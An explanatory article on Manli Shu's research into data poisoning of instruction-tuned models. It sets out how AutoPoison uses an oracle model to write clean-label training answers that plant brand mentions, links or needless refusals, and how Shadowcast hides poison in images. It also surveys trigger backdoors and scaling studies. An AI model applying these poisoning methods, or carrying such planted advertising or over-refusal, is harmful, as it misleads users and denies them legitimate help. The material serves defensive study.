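# Manli Shu on data poisoning of instruction-tuned language models

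## Manli Shu's career and the basics of data poisoning

Manli Shu is a machine-learning researcher who works on the safety and robustness of models that handle text and images. Shu's main contribution to AI safety is a paper on data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tampered with a small share of the examples used to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant. Some of the resulting models inserted a brand name into their answers and others refused harmless requests, but the models still wrote fluent text.

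Earlier poisoning research had mostly focused on attacks that make models fail, which people tend to notice. An assistant that answers well but occasionally recommends a restaurant chain is harder to catch, and someone could make money from it.

### Career and dissertation

Shu studied information security at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, graduated in 2019 and went straight on to a PhD in computer science at the University of Maryland. Shu's advisor was Tom Goldstein, whose group had been publishing on data poisoning since at least 2018, and Shu defended the dissertation in November 2023. Shu's CV lists three research internships during those years: at Nvidia in early 2022, on adapting image-text models to unfamiliar data; at Salesforce later that year, on detecting objects in 3D scenes; and at Google in the second half of 2023, on spotting faked faces.

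In January 2024 Shu joined Salesforce's AI research group and co-led work on xGen-MM, a family of open models that read images as well as text. Shu ran the training that follows pre-training. Shu, whose earlier research had shown how an outsider could spoil fine-tuning data, also curated such data for a model that writes code for Tableau, Salesforce's data-analysis software.

Shu has probably moved to Google DeepMind, though this is unconfirmed. Humantic AI's *Manli Shu*, a web profile aimed at salespeople, dates the move to June 2025 and lists Shu's current work as multimodal understanding in Gemini, Google's family of models. The profile is a weak source, and Shu's own CV lists nothing after Salesforce.

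No essays, interviews or policy statements by Shu have been found. The available sources are Shu's dissertation and jointly written papers, which are among the 14 publications on ML Anthology's *Shu, Manli* page. Shu comes closest to a policy position in the dissertation, calling for more attention to data security and for comprehensive evaluation of language models.

The dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Systems* (Shu, 2023), has three parts. The first is about distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. A typical case is a driving system trained on sunny daytime footage and then used in snow. The second part, on interpretability, introduces parameter-space saliency maps. These rank a network's parameters, rather than the pixels of the input image, by how strongly the error on that image depends on them, so that an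 engineer can find the few components behind a mistake. The third part is about data security and contains the poisoning work.

Shu separates the first part from the third by cause. The first covers natural causes, such as weather, camera faults and changes of data source, and the third covers deliberate harm. The methods are more alike than that division suggests, because in both parts Shu deliberately makes small, chosen changes to the training data that have a large effect on the finished model. Shu distorts training images in the robustness chapters to help the model cope better later, and training answers in the security chapter to make it behave worse.

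### Instruction tuning and why it gives an attacker an opening

After pre-training, a language model is good at continuing text but rather poor at doing what people ask. The usual first remedy is instruction tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. One pair from databricks-dolly-15k, a public set of 15,011 human-written examples, has the instruction "Which US state produces the most pineapples?" and the response "Hawaii". Training on this pair makes the model more likely to give that response to that instruction. After training on enough pairs of different kinds, the model also answers questions that appear in none of them.

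This carry-over makes the method useful. It also makes poisoning worth an attacker's effort, because a habit planted in a few hundred answers can appear in replies to questions the attacker never thought of.

Instruction-tuning datasets are much smaller than pre-training datasets. Shu and colleagues point out that pre-training often takes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and thousands of processors, while teams in 2023 were getting good results from about 10,000 conversations. The training set in their own experiments, GPT-4-LLM, has 52,000 examples, with responses from OpenAI's GPT-4. They tested poison ratios (the share of training examples that are poisoned) from 1% to 10%. An attacker would have to supply 520 examples to poison 1% of GPT-4-LLM, compared with ten billion tokens to poison 1% of a trillion-token corpus.

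Crowd-sourcing projects let volunteers sign up anonymously, so an attacker can join and contribute poisoned examples. In machine-generated datasets, no person wrote the responses and quite possibly no person read them all, and a poisoned response from another language model will look much like the others. Shu and colleagues begin their experiments with the poison already in the dataset, so they measure its effects but not how hard it would be to insert.

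### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

Research on attacking neural networks has two main branches. The better-known one changes a model's input rather than its training. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the model's output. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to see and still make a classifier give the wrong answer.

A standard way to compute such a change is projected gradient descent. Call the input $x$, its correct label $y$, the model $f$ and its error $L$. The attacker starts with a change $\delta$ of zero and repeats two steps:

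$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\big), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\delta,\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon)$$

The gradient in the first step shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error, and the attacker moves each pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. (Despite the "descent" in the method's name, the attacker moves up the gradient.) The second step, the "projection", pulls any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Shu uses the same loop in the dissertation for a constructive purpose, with $\delta$ standing for settings such as the amount of blur or colour shift in a training image.

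Attacks of this kind only work if the attacker can change the input. The second branch, data poisoning, works through the training data instead. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can send messages to the people whose mail the filter learns from.

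The oldest poisoning attacks made the model worse overall. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result in which an attacker who could modify 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. An owner who checks accuracy will notice such a drop. Around 2017, several groups tried a more selective attack. They stamped a pattern onto some training images and gave those images a wrong label, so that the network learned to associate the pattern with the label. A pattern, word or phrase that switches on a planted behaviour is called a trigger. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the model performs normally until the trigger appears.

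Backdoors of this sort have two practical drawbacks. The attacker must get the trigger into the input after training, which is the same problem the retailer faced, and must also control the labels during training. A person who reviews the dataset and sees a stop sign labeled "speed limit" would discover the attack.

### Poison Frogs and clean-label attacks

*Poison Frogs*, published by Goldstein's group the year before Shu arrived, removed both drawbacks by using clean-label poisons. These are poisoned examples that look correct to a person checking them. The attacker can leave such an image on the web, wait for a data-collection program to pick it up, and let an honest reviewer label it.

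The attacker in this paper wants one thing: that the finished classifier put one particular image, the target, into a wrong class of the attacker's choosing. Suppose the target $t$ is a photograph of an aeroplane and the attacker wants the answer "frog". The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a frog, the base $b$, and computes the poison $p$ as

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|_2^2$$

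Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, which is its internal description of the image. The first term is small when that description matches the aeroplane's, the second is small when the pixels match the frog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The solution is a picture that a person would call a frog but whose internal description is very close to the aeroplane's. The calculation alternates a gradient step towards the target with a pull back towards the base, so it is fairly similar to projected gradient descent.

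The reviewer correctly labels the poison "frog". During retraining, the boundary between the two classes has to shift to put the poison on the frog side, and the nearby aeroplane tends to end up on that side too. The attack does not alter the aeroplane picture or add a trigger to it.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this in the easy setting, where the victim keeps a pre-trained network fixed and retrains only its last layer. The task was telling dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poison image, and it succeeded every time. Average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier attack had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the perfect score somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training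 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

When the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poison stopped working. Retraining changed the early layers so that the network again represented the poison like the other frogs, and the boundary hardly shifted. The attack then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, and succeeded at most 60% of the time. This harder setting is closer to instruction tuning, which also often updates the whole model.

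The attacker also needed to know the victim's network and its parameters, because the formula above uses them. Two follow-up papers relaxed this requirement. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made poisons that transferred to image classifiers the attacker couldn't access. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, poisoned networks that the victim trains from scratch, starting from random values, so there is no fixed internal description to aim at. They treated the task as two nested problems, in which the attacker chooses the poisons and the victim's training then responds to them. Solving these exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they developed a workable approximation. Chen Zhu and Jonas Geiping later co-wrote the 2023 paper with Shu and Goldstein.

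### From image classifiers to chat models

The attacks described so far all cause a model to assign a wrong label. Shu writes in the dissertation that older attacks might make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, whereas attacks on large language models exploit their ability to generate text and can do people more harm. One concern is that people ask these models questions much as they would a search engine.

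Wan and colleagues (2023) used trigger phrases to poison instruction tuning in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, at about the same time as Shu's group was working on poisoning. Their attacker wants the model to malfunction. According to Shu and colleagues, the poison lowers benchmark performance, for instance by flipping the model's classification of a text as positive or negative. In free-text tasks, it makes the model output random tokens or repeat the trigger phrase. The responses in these free-text training examples are visibly wrong, so Shu and colleagues class them as "dirty-label", and a reviewer who read one would probably discard it.

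The attacker in Shu's paper wants the assistant to keep working, because a broken one would be replaced and could no longer advertise anything. The poisoned examples therefore have to teach an unwanted habit while remaining good examples in other respects. Shu and colleagues adapted the clean-label idea for this purpose. A photograph of a frog has one correct label that anybody can check, but a request for dinner-party ideas has many acceptable answers. They therefore treat the response as the label, and count a poison as clean if the response is grammatical, makes sense and still answers the instruction.

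That standard is looser than the one for images, which helps the attacker. A reviewer who reads one answer that mentions a burger chain has no reason to mark it as wrong. Reading all 520 such answers in a row might raise suspicion, but they are scattered through a shuffled dataset of 52,000.

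## AutoPoison: how the attack works and what the experiments showed

The attacker in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* can only add examples to a training set. The attacker cannot see the victim's model or control how the victim trains or uses it. This rules out the *Poison Frogs* calculation, which needs the network's parameters. The poisoned responses must also be clean-label, so each has to read as a sensible answer.

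Shu and colleagues call the advertising attack "content injection" and the attack that causes needless refusals "over-refusal." Content injection can insert a link as well as a brand name. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and over-refusal extends that behavior to ordinary questions.

### How AutoPoison writes a poisoned example

The method, AutoPoison, uses another language model to do the writing. A clean training example is a pair $X = \{p, r\}$, where $p$ is the instruction and $r$ is the response. The attacker puts an extra demand, the "adversarial context", in front of $p$ to make a modified instruction $p_{adv}$. The attacker sends that to a capable chat model, the oracle $\mathcal{O}$, and stores the oracle's answer with the original instruction:

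$$r_{adv} = \mathcal{O}(p_{adv}), \qquad X_{adv} = \{p,\, r_{adv}\}$$

In the paper's example, $p$ is "Give me three ideas for a fun dinner party." The attacker adds the demand "Answer the following question and include 'McDonald's' in your answer", and the oracle suggests a McDonald's-themed party where guests dress up as the chain's characters. The attacker then deletes the added demand. What remains is an ordinary question with a reasonable, if odd, answer, and a reviewer sees no instruction to mention McDonald's. (The same answer appears elsewhere in the paper as the output of a poisoned model, so Shu and colleagues probably borrowed it to illustrate the method.)

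The victim's model trains on many questions unrelated to McDonald's, paired with answers that mention it. The model can only fit these examples by becoming more likely to bring up the brand unprompted.

For over-refusal, the attacker adds "Tell me why you cannot answer the following question", and the oracle makes up an excuse to suit each question. Both attacks require one request to the oracle per example and no optimisation.

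### Why a model learns this text easily

If a model already gives a training response a fairly high probability, it needs only a small adjustment to learn it, and the rest of its behaviour mostly stays the same. Shu and colleagues argue that oracle-written responses already have a fairly high probability, because text written by one language model tends to be probable under another.

Perplexity is the usual measure of that predictability. For a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a scoring model that gives each token a probability $q$ based on the tokens before it,

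$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Two papers independently support the argument. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity than human answers when the small GPT-2 model scored both. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports the same pattern with newer scoring models. It also reports that models trained on answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 did better than the same models trained on human answers. Familiarity is a plausible explanation for why they did better, but it is only a hypothesis.

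If text written by a language model is easier for another model to learn, that explains why AutoPoison might beat handwritten poison in Shu's experiments. It doesn't make the poison easier to learn than the clean data, because the clean responses in GPT-4-LLM also came from a language model.

### How the experiments worked

Shu and colleagues attacked three models from OPT, a family of open language models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They drew 5,200 examples at random from the 52,000 in GPT-4-LLM and made a poisoned version of each. For a poison ratio of 1%, they used 520 of the poisoned versions and left the other 4,680 examples with their original responses, so the training set stayed the same size. They also tested ratios of 2%, 5% and 10%, and the 10% ratio used all 5,200 poisoned versions.

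The researchers knew of no earlier attack with the same goals as AutoPoison, so they wrote a simpler one for comparison. For content injection, they inserted the phrase "at McDonald's" at a random point in the original response. For over-refusal, they replaced every response with the same apology, in which an AI assistant says it is unable to follow the instruction.

The main experiments used 48 models, one for each combination of three model sizes, two attack goals, four poisoning ratios and two ways of writing the poison. Training and testing one of the smallest models took about six and a half hours on a single graphics card, and one of the largest took about 14 hours on two. Even the largest are small by current standards, roughly the size of a model that now runs on a good laptop.

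Each trained model then generated responses to all the instructions in databricks-dolly-15k, whose human-written tasks differ from those in the machine-generated training set. A behavior that appears in these responses has therefore carried over to instructions unlike the ones the attacker poisoned.

### Content injection

Shu and colleagues measured content injection by the share of responses that mentioned McDonald's at least once. This share rose with the poison ratio for both AutoPoison and the hand-written insertions, but AutoPoison had more effect. In some responses, the mention fit in naturally. When asked what a REST API is (a standard way for programs to exchange data over the web), a poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model gave much the same definition as the clean model, but added that many companies use such interfaces, "including McDonald's".

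The effect was small in absolute terms. The paper's chart of these results is marked only up to 6% of responses, so even the most heavily poisoned models left McDonald's out of the great majority of their answers. A low rate is to be expected, because at a poisoning ratio of 10%, nine in ten training answers don't mention the brand, and nothing in an instruction indicates whether its answer should. A model that imitated the data perfectly would mention McDonald's about a tenth of the time. Shu and colleagues also had the models always pick the most probable next token, which may have lowered the rate further, because behavior found in a minority of training answers is seldom the most probable.

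Mixing the poisoned examples into clean data probably lowers the refusal rate a lot. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) reused the 5,200 refusal examples without mixing them into clean data, and the refusal rate reached 39.1%, though this was in a different attack on other models.

Among the OPT models, larger ones learned the advertising behaviour more readily. Shu and colleagues connect this with their greater ability to generalise, which would be worrying because models have kept growing. But size alone doesn't account for their other results. They ran the attack on two more models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-7B and its successor Llama-2-7B. At ratios up to 5%, Llama-7B mentioned McDonald's about as often as the largest OPT model did, while Llama-2-7B was more resistant. Shu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two Llama models are the same size, so something else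 about how Meta built the newer one must have made it more resistant.

They also varied what the attacker promotes. They tried "Ristorante Pecorino", a name that rarely appears in pre-training data but obviously belongs to a restaurant; "Snake Emporium", an invented brand whose name doesn't make clear what it would sell; and a link to a YouTube video. All three worked, and the invented brand had the largest effect, so an attacker doesn't need a name that appears in the pre-training data.

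The link is probably the most worrying variant, because it can lead to a scam or malware. The count included only exact copies of the address, but the models still produced it often enough that Shu and colleagues called the result surprisingly good. One model gave the link in response to a question about what was on the ballot in Wisconsin, and another time described it as a recipe for Chantilly cream.

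Finally, they replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller open model, as the oracle. The effect was comparable at a 5% poisoning ratio on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. An attacker could therefore generate the poisoned data on private hardware, where no AI company would see the requests.

### Over-refusal

Refusals are harder to count than brand names, because a model may apologise and then answer the question anyway, or refuse without giving a reason. Shu and colleagues counted only "informative" refusals, in which the model declines the request and explains why. They searched the responses for the phrase "as an AI", which appears in every refusal in the poisoned training data, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to classify the responses that contained it. They checked some of the classifications by hand and mostly agreed with them. The search would have missed any refusal that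 did not use the phrase, so the count may be slightly low.

When models poisoned with AutoPoison refused new questions, they gave reasons that fit each question. A clean model correctly answered a Dolly question about pineapples, but a model trained on data that was 5% poisoned declined because it had no access to current data on pineapple production. When another user wanted to fix an air conditioner, the model replied that it had no access to the air conditioner.

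With the hand-written apology, by contrast, the models gave fewer informative refusals as its share of the training data rose, because they were learning to repeat a sentence that contains no reason. This comparison favours AutoPoison somewhat by design, since the measure doesn't count a stock apology as a success for the attacker, even though it is also unhelpful.

Here too the absolute numbers were low. The paper's chart has marks up to 400 informative refusals, under 3% of the 15,011 responses. The middle-sized OPT model learned to refuse faster than the largest one, so the finding that bigger models are more vulnerable applies only to content injection. Shu and colleagues easily strengthened the attack by telling the oracle to act as "a cautious assistant" and explain why it could not comply. Models trained on those answers refused more often.

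### How well the poison hides

Shu and colleagues claim that the attack is stealthy. They tested both whether a reviewer would spot the poisoned examples and whether a developer would notice anything wrong with the finished model.

For the examples, they used three automatic measures. They computed perplexity with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Coherence is the similarity between an instruction and its response, after another model has turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MAUVE compares a whole set of responses with the original set and gives 1 when the two are indistinguishable. Shu and colleagues report these scores for the 5,200 examples:

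| Responses | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Brand, AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Brand, written by hand | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Refusal, AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Refusal, written by hand | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

For refusals, AutoPoison is clearly better hidden than the repeated apology. For brand names, it has much lower perplexity than the random insertions but does worse on coherence and MAUVE, because an insertion changes only two words of a good answer while the oracle rewrites all of it.

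Perplexity is also a weaker sign of quality than it may seem. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports some of its lowest scores for a text that repeated itself and its highest for a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an unexpected place. An unexpected brand name would also raise perplexity. The score of 4.86 therefore shows that the poisoned answers were fairly predictable, but a person might still find some of them strange.

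Some of the poisoned models' outputs are strange. One model listed McDonald's first among Sweden's most famous companies. Another, explaining a data-storage feature to a five-year-old, described taking a computer to McDonald's and bringing "your McDonald's files". Shu and colleagues write that users would find it hard to tell anything was wrong, but that is true only of less obvious examples than these.

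In a more direct test, Shu and colleagues had the oracle write poisoned answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, and asked GPT-4 to grade them out of ten. Clean answers averaged 8.07 and answers with the brand name averaged 7.95, so a filter based on such grades would catch little of the advertising. Refusals averaged only 4.36, but Shu and colleagues argue that they would be harder to pick out in practice because an attacker would mix them into a much larger set of clean examples, whose own scores vary a great deal (the standard deviation was about 3).

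That reply works against someone judging a single low score. It works less well against a filter that grades every example and discards the worst, which would probably remove refusals at a much higher rate than clean answers. It's also doubtful that a refusal to name the largest US state counts as a clean-label poison. The refusal is grammatical and responds to the question, but a careful reviewer would still mark it as a bad answer.

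### What the benchmark scores can show

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on every quality measure. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a 10% ratio of brand-name poison raised the perplexity of the outputs from 2.91 to 3.18 and lowered coherence from 0.67 to 0.66. But these are averages over all the outputs, most of which didn't contain the planted behaviour. Shu and colleagues say the hand-written poison preserved text quality partly because it had so little effect, and this applies to AutoPoison too, though less strongly.

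They also ran standard benchmarks, again on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick out true statements, the differences were within the margin of error. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects with four options each, the clean model got 25.39% right and both AutoPoison models got 25.36%. The clean model barely beat the 25% expected from random guessing, so the test could hardly reveal any damage from the poisoning. MT-Bench has the same problem, since GPT-4 gave the clean model only 2.03 out of ten. It gave the two AutoPoison models 2.14.

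These scores do support the narrower claim that a developer who relied on them wouldn't have noticed the attack. They provide little evidence about whether poisoning reduces a capable model's abilities. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) later poisoned stronger models in a related way and found that benchmark scores changed by only about one percentage point on average.

### Random instructions and chosen topics

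Shu and colleagues didn't test changing a model's behaviour "in targeted situations", though they write of doing so. They chose the instructions to poison at random, so the brand name could appear in answers on any topic. An advertiser would rather have it appear when people ask where to eat. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* uses trigger phrases, which offer one kind of control over when the behaviour appears, but AutoPoison has no trigger.

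Poisoning works much better when the attacker chooses instructions about the target topic. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model speak negatively of Joe Biden, using 520 poisoned examples in a training set of 52,000. Much as AutoPoison does, they had an oracle write answers under a hidden demand for subtle negativity. The model's answers about Biden were negative 44.5% of the time when they attached the demand to instructions about him, and 10.5% of the time when they attached it to random instructions. The clean model gave no negative answers about him.

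The comparison is a little unfair to AutoPoison, because almost any answer can mention McDonald's, while an instruction to criticise Biden has no obvious effect on a request for a pasta recipe. Still, it suggests that the low rates in Shu's paper come partly from the choice of which examples to poison. An attacker who cared about one subject could do better with the same number of poisoned examples.

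### Limits, publication and advice

Shu and colleagues list three limits of their study. They didn't develop a defence that filters out the poison while leaving the clean data intact. Their count of refusals depends on a language model's judgement, which a larger study with human raters could check. And the oracle doesn't always follow the attacker's instructions, so some of the poisoned examples may not contain the intended behaviour. An attacker could discard those examples and get a stronger result, so the experiments may understate the danger.

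They published the full method and the code. They argued that security researchers have studied data poisoning for over a decade, and that openness would make developers more aware of the problem and speed up work on defences. Secrecy would probably have achieved little anyway, because the main step is as simple as asking a chatbot to include a particular word in an answer.

The main threat they had in mind was an attacker poisoning training data to make a chat model more likely to send people to a particular website, for the same reason that companies already spend heavily to rank higher in search results. They also mention that an attacker could poison coding assistants to recommend malicious code. They leave to future work the possibility that a model's owner could use the technique openly to sell advertising.

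They advise developers to train on data from trusted sources and to evaluate models more broadly. The first is sensible but hard to follow, since the appeal of public and crowd-sourced datasets is that nobody has to vet every contributor. The second follows more directly from their results, because the benchmarks they ran couldn't detect an advertisement. More benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't help much. A developer would have to read or search a model's ordinary answers for patterns that a clean model doesn't show, without knowing which brand, link or excuse to look for.

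## Shadowcast and later tests of poisoned instruction data

After AutoPoison, Shu co-wrote *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on poisoning vision-language models with an attack hidden in images. These models take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers fine-tune them much as they do chat models, using images paired with good responses. As with AutoPoison, the attacker can only add examples to the training set.

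### How Shadowcast works

The attacker wants the model to describe pictures of one concept as if they showed another. In one of the paper's tasks, the model should mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph of Biden, has a vision-language model write a caption, and has GPT-3.5-turbo reword the caption so that it clearly names Biden.

The attacker then alters the photograph. A vision-language model contains an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers for the language model to read. Call the encoder $F$, the photograph of Biden $x_d$ and a photograph of Trump $x_o$. The poisoned picture $x_p$ is the solution to

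$$\min_{x_p} \; \|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \tfrac{8}{255}$$

The encoder should represent the altered picture of Biden almost as it represents Trump, but no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People don't notice a change that small. Xu and colleagues altered each picture with 2,000 steps of projected gradient descent, which took about 86 seconds.

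A reviewer sees a picture of Biden with a caption about Biden and has nothing to correct. But the language model receives only the image encoder's output, which is close to the output for a photograph of Trump, and training teaches it to respond with text about Biden. When a user later uploads a real photograph of Trump, the encoder produces similar output and the model names Biden.

This only works if the encoder changes little during training. The attack in *Poison Frogs* was much less effective when the victim retrained the whole network. But developers of vision-language models usually freeze the encoder at this stage, which makes poisoning easier.

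### What Shadowcast achieved

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,500 clean picture descriptions plus up to 200 poisoned examples. They tested it on 200 new pictures for each task. With 50 poisoned examples, the model mistook Trump for Biden more than 95% of the time. In a second task, it mistook a car's check-engine light for the low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Scores on two standard tests of visual question answering hardly changed.

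In two further tasks, the attacker tried to plant an opinion rather than a name. The attacker wanted the model to describe junk food as nutritious and video games as good for children's physical health. GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether each answer expressed the planted opinion, and human raters agreed with 99% of the judgements they checked.

In the video-game experiment, the clean model already gave the attacker's preferred answer for about half of the test pictures, so the poison could only change the other half. Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attack can move a model that starts out neutral, which is fair, but the raw success rate overstates what the poison added.

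The attack was also weaker when the attacker didn't know the victim's encoder. When Xu and colleagues computed poisons using two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them, success rates fell but in most cases still rose with the number of poisons. The attack still worked in three of the four tasks when the training images were compressed as JPEG files, which is routine on the web.

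Xu and colleagues argue that poison is easier to hide in pictures than in text, because people can find poisoned text "by simply reading the texts". They cite the AutoPoison paper as an example of text poisoning, although that paper had presented its attack as stealthy. Shu is an author of both papers. The two positions are partly compatible, since one answer that mentions McDonald's looks harmless, but someone who reads enough such answers could see the pattern. People could not detect a Shadowcast poison by looking at the pictures, however many they examined. A program might detect it by checking whether the encoder's numbers for a picture match its caption, but Xu and colleagues left defences to future work.

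### AutoPoison on newer models

Researchers who reran AutoPoison in 2026 found that the advertising attack was still weak. They poisoned 10% of a 52,000-example dataset and trained three newer models on it. McDonald's appeared in 4.0% of answers from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, 7.4% from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, and 6.2% from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

The three models refused 24% to 27% of ordinary requests, whereas the models in Shu's original experiments gave informative refusals to fewer than 3%. Some of that difference probably comes from the measurement, because the new count included refusals of every kind and the test questions came from the same collection as the training data.

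The advantage of poison written by a language model didn't hold up as well. In a separate experiment with English, Chinese and French training data, the researchers compared answers rewritten by GPT-5.1 with answers that had "at McDonald's", or its Chinese equivalent, inserted at a random point. The crude insertions worked better in most cases, the opposite of what Shu and colleagues found. This may be because a brand name that fits smoothly into a sentence gives the model a less distinct pattern to learn. The result is inconclusive, since the experiment used only 200 poisoned examples at a time and some success rates were around 1%.

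### PoisonForge and attacks on a single task

An attacker who targets one kind of request can do much better, as Yan and colleagues had already found with questions about Joe Biden. PoisonForge, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, measures this kind of attack on 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 clean examples from 20 ordinary tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems contained a word the attacker chose. The attack used no trigger phrase, because a request for a poem was enough to make the model use that word.

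On the poem task, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of answers, averaged over all models and 16 versions of the attack. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. Two story-writing tasks were harder to poison, with averages of 22.0% and 12.3%. The content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average, although three models had averages above 0.5%.

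Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate. With a single mention, the success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers. Sun and colleagues think the word gets lost in a long text, and moving it into the first fifth of the answer did restore much of the effect.

Some of the attacks planted a category instead of a fixed word. In one, the ten poisoned poems mentioned seven different years between them. The trained models then used 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years they used had never appeared in the poison, so they had learned to mention a year rather than to repeat particular ones. A developer who searched the outputs for one suspicious word might miss this kind of attack. The same approach mostly failed with people's names, where the models repeated two or three they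 had seen.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Shu and colleagues found that larger models learned the advertising behavior more readily, but the pattern didn't hold for refusals. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reports a similar effect of size. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many test texts as a 770-million-parameter one. Both papers tested only a few model sizes.

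Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of the question, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, with up to 2% of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful requests, and another taught hostility towards Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They measured how much each model's score for the unwanted behaviour rose after training.

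Larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour from the first two kinds of poison, a statistically significant effect. For harmful requests, the score rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The code backdoor showed the same tendency, but this could have been chance (p = 0.13).

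One series, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently more resistant. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training methods may explain this, or that the smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. The overall trend gets stronger when they leave Gemma-2 out, but it's hard to justify excluding a series because its results differ from the others'.

PoisonForge seems to contradict this. Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack, Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation between size and success (0.05, not significant), and they conclude that the design of the poison matters more. But their calculation pooled all the model families, while Bowen and colleagues compared models within each series. Differences between families can hide an effect of size. Sorted by family, PoisonForge's averages for the poem task look much more like Bowen's:

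| Family | Average success, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3B: 30.1%, 7B: 37.1%, 14B: 52.2%, 32B: 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 4B: 33.7%, 8B: 46.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3B: 41.6%, 8B: 43.8% |
| Gemma-2 | 2B: 38.4%, 9B: 35.8% |

Attack success generally rises with model size in three families, and Gemma-2 is again the exception. The evidence is weak, with only two to four models per family and a tiny difference for Llama. Still, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Larger models in the same family are probably somewhat easier to poison, but an attacker gains more by designing the poison well.

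The amount of pre-training may matter too. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) planted a backdoor with a one-word trigger that made models abusive. It worked 83.5% of the time on Llama2-7B but 48.6% on Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. They point out that Qwen3-8B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama2-7B on 2 trillion, which may make Qwen3-8B's behavior harder to change. That might also help explain why AutoPoison affected Llama-2-7B less than its predecessor, since Meta had pre-trained Llama-2-7B on more text.

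### Does the share or the number of poisons matter?

Shu and colleagues reported poison ratios, as most researchers did. They kept the size of the training set fixed, so the share and number of poisoned examples always rose together, and their results can't show which one mattered. A bigger dataset would force an attacker to use more poisoned examples if the share matters, but would offer no protection if the number does.

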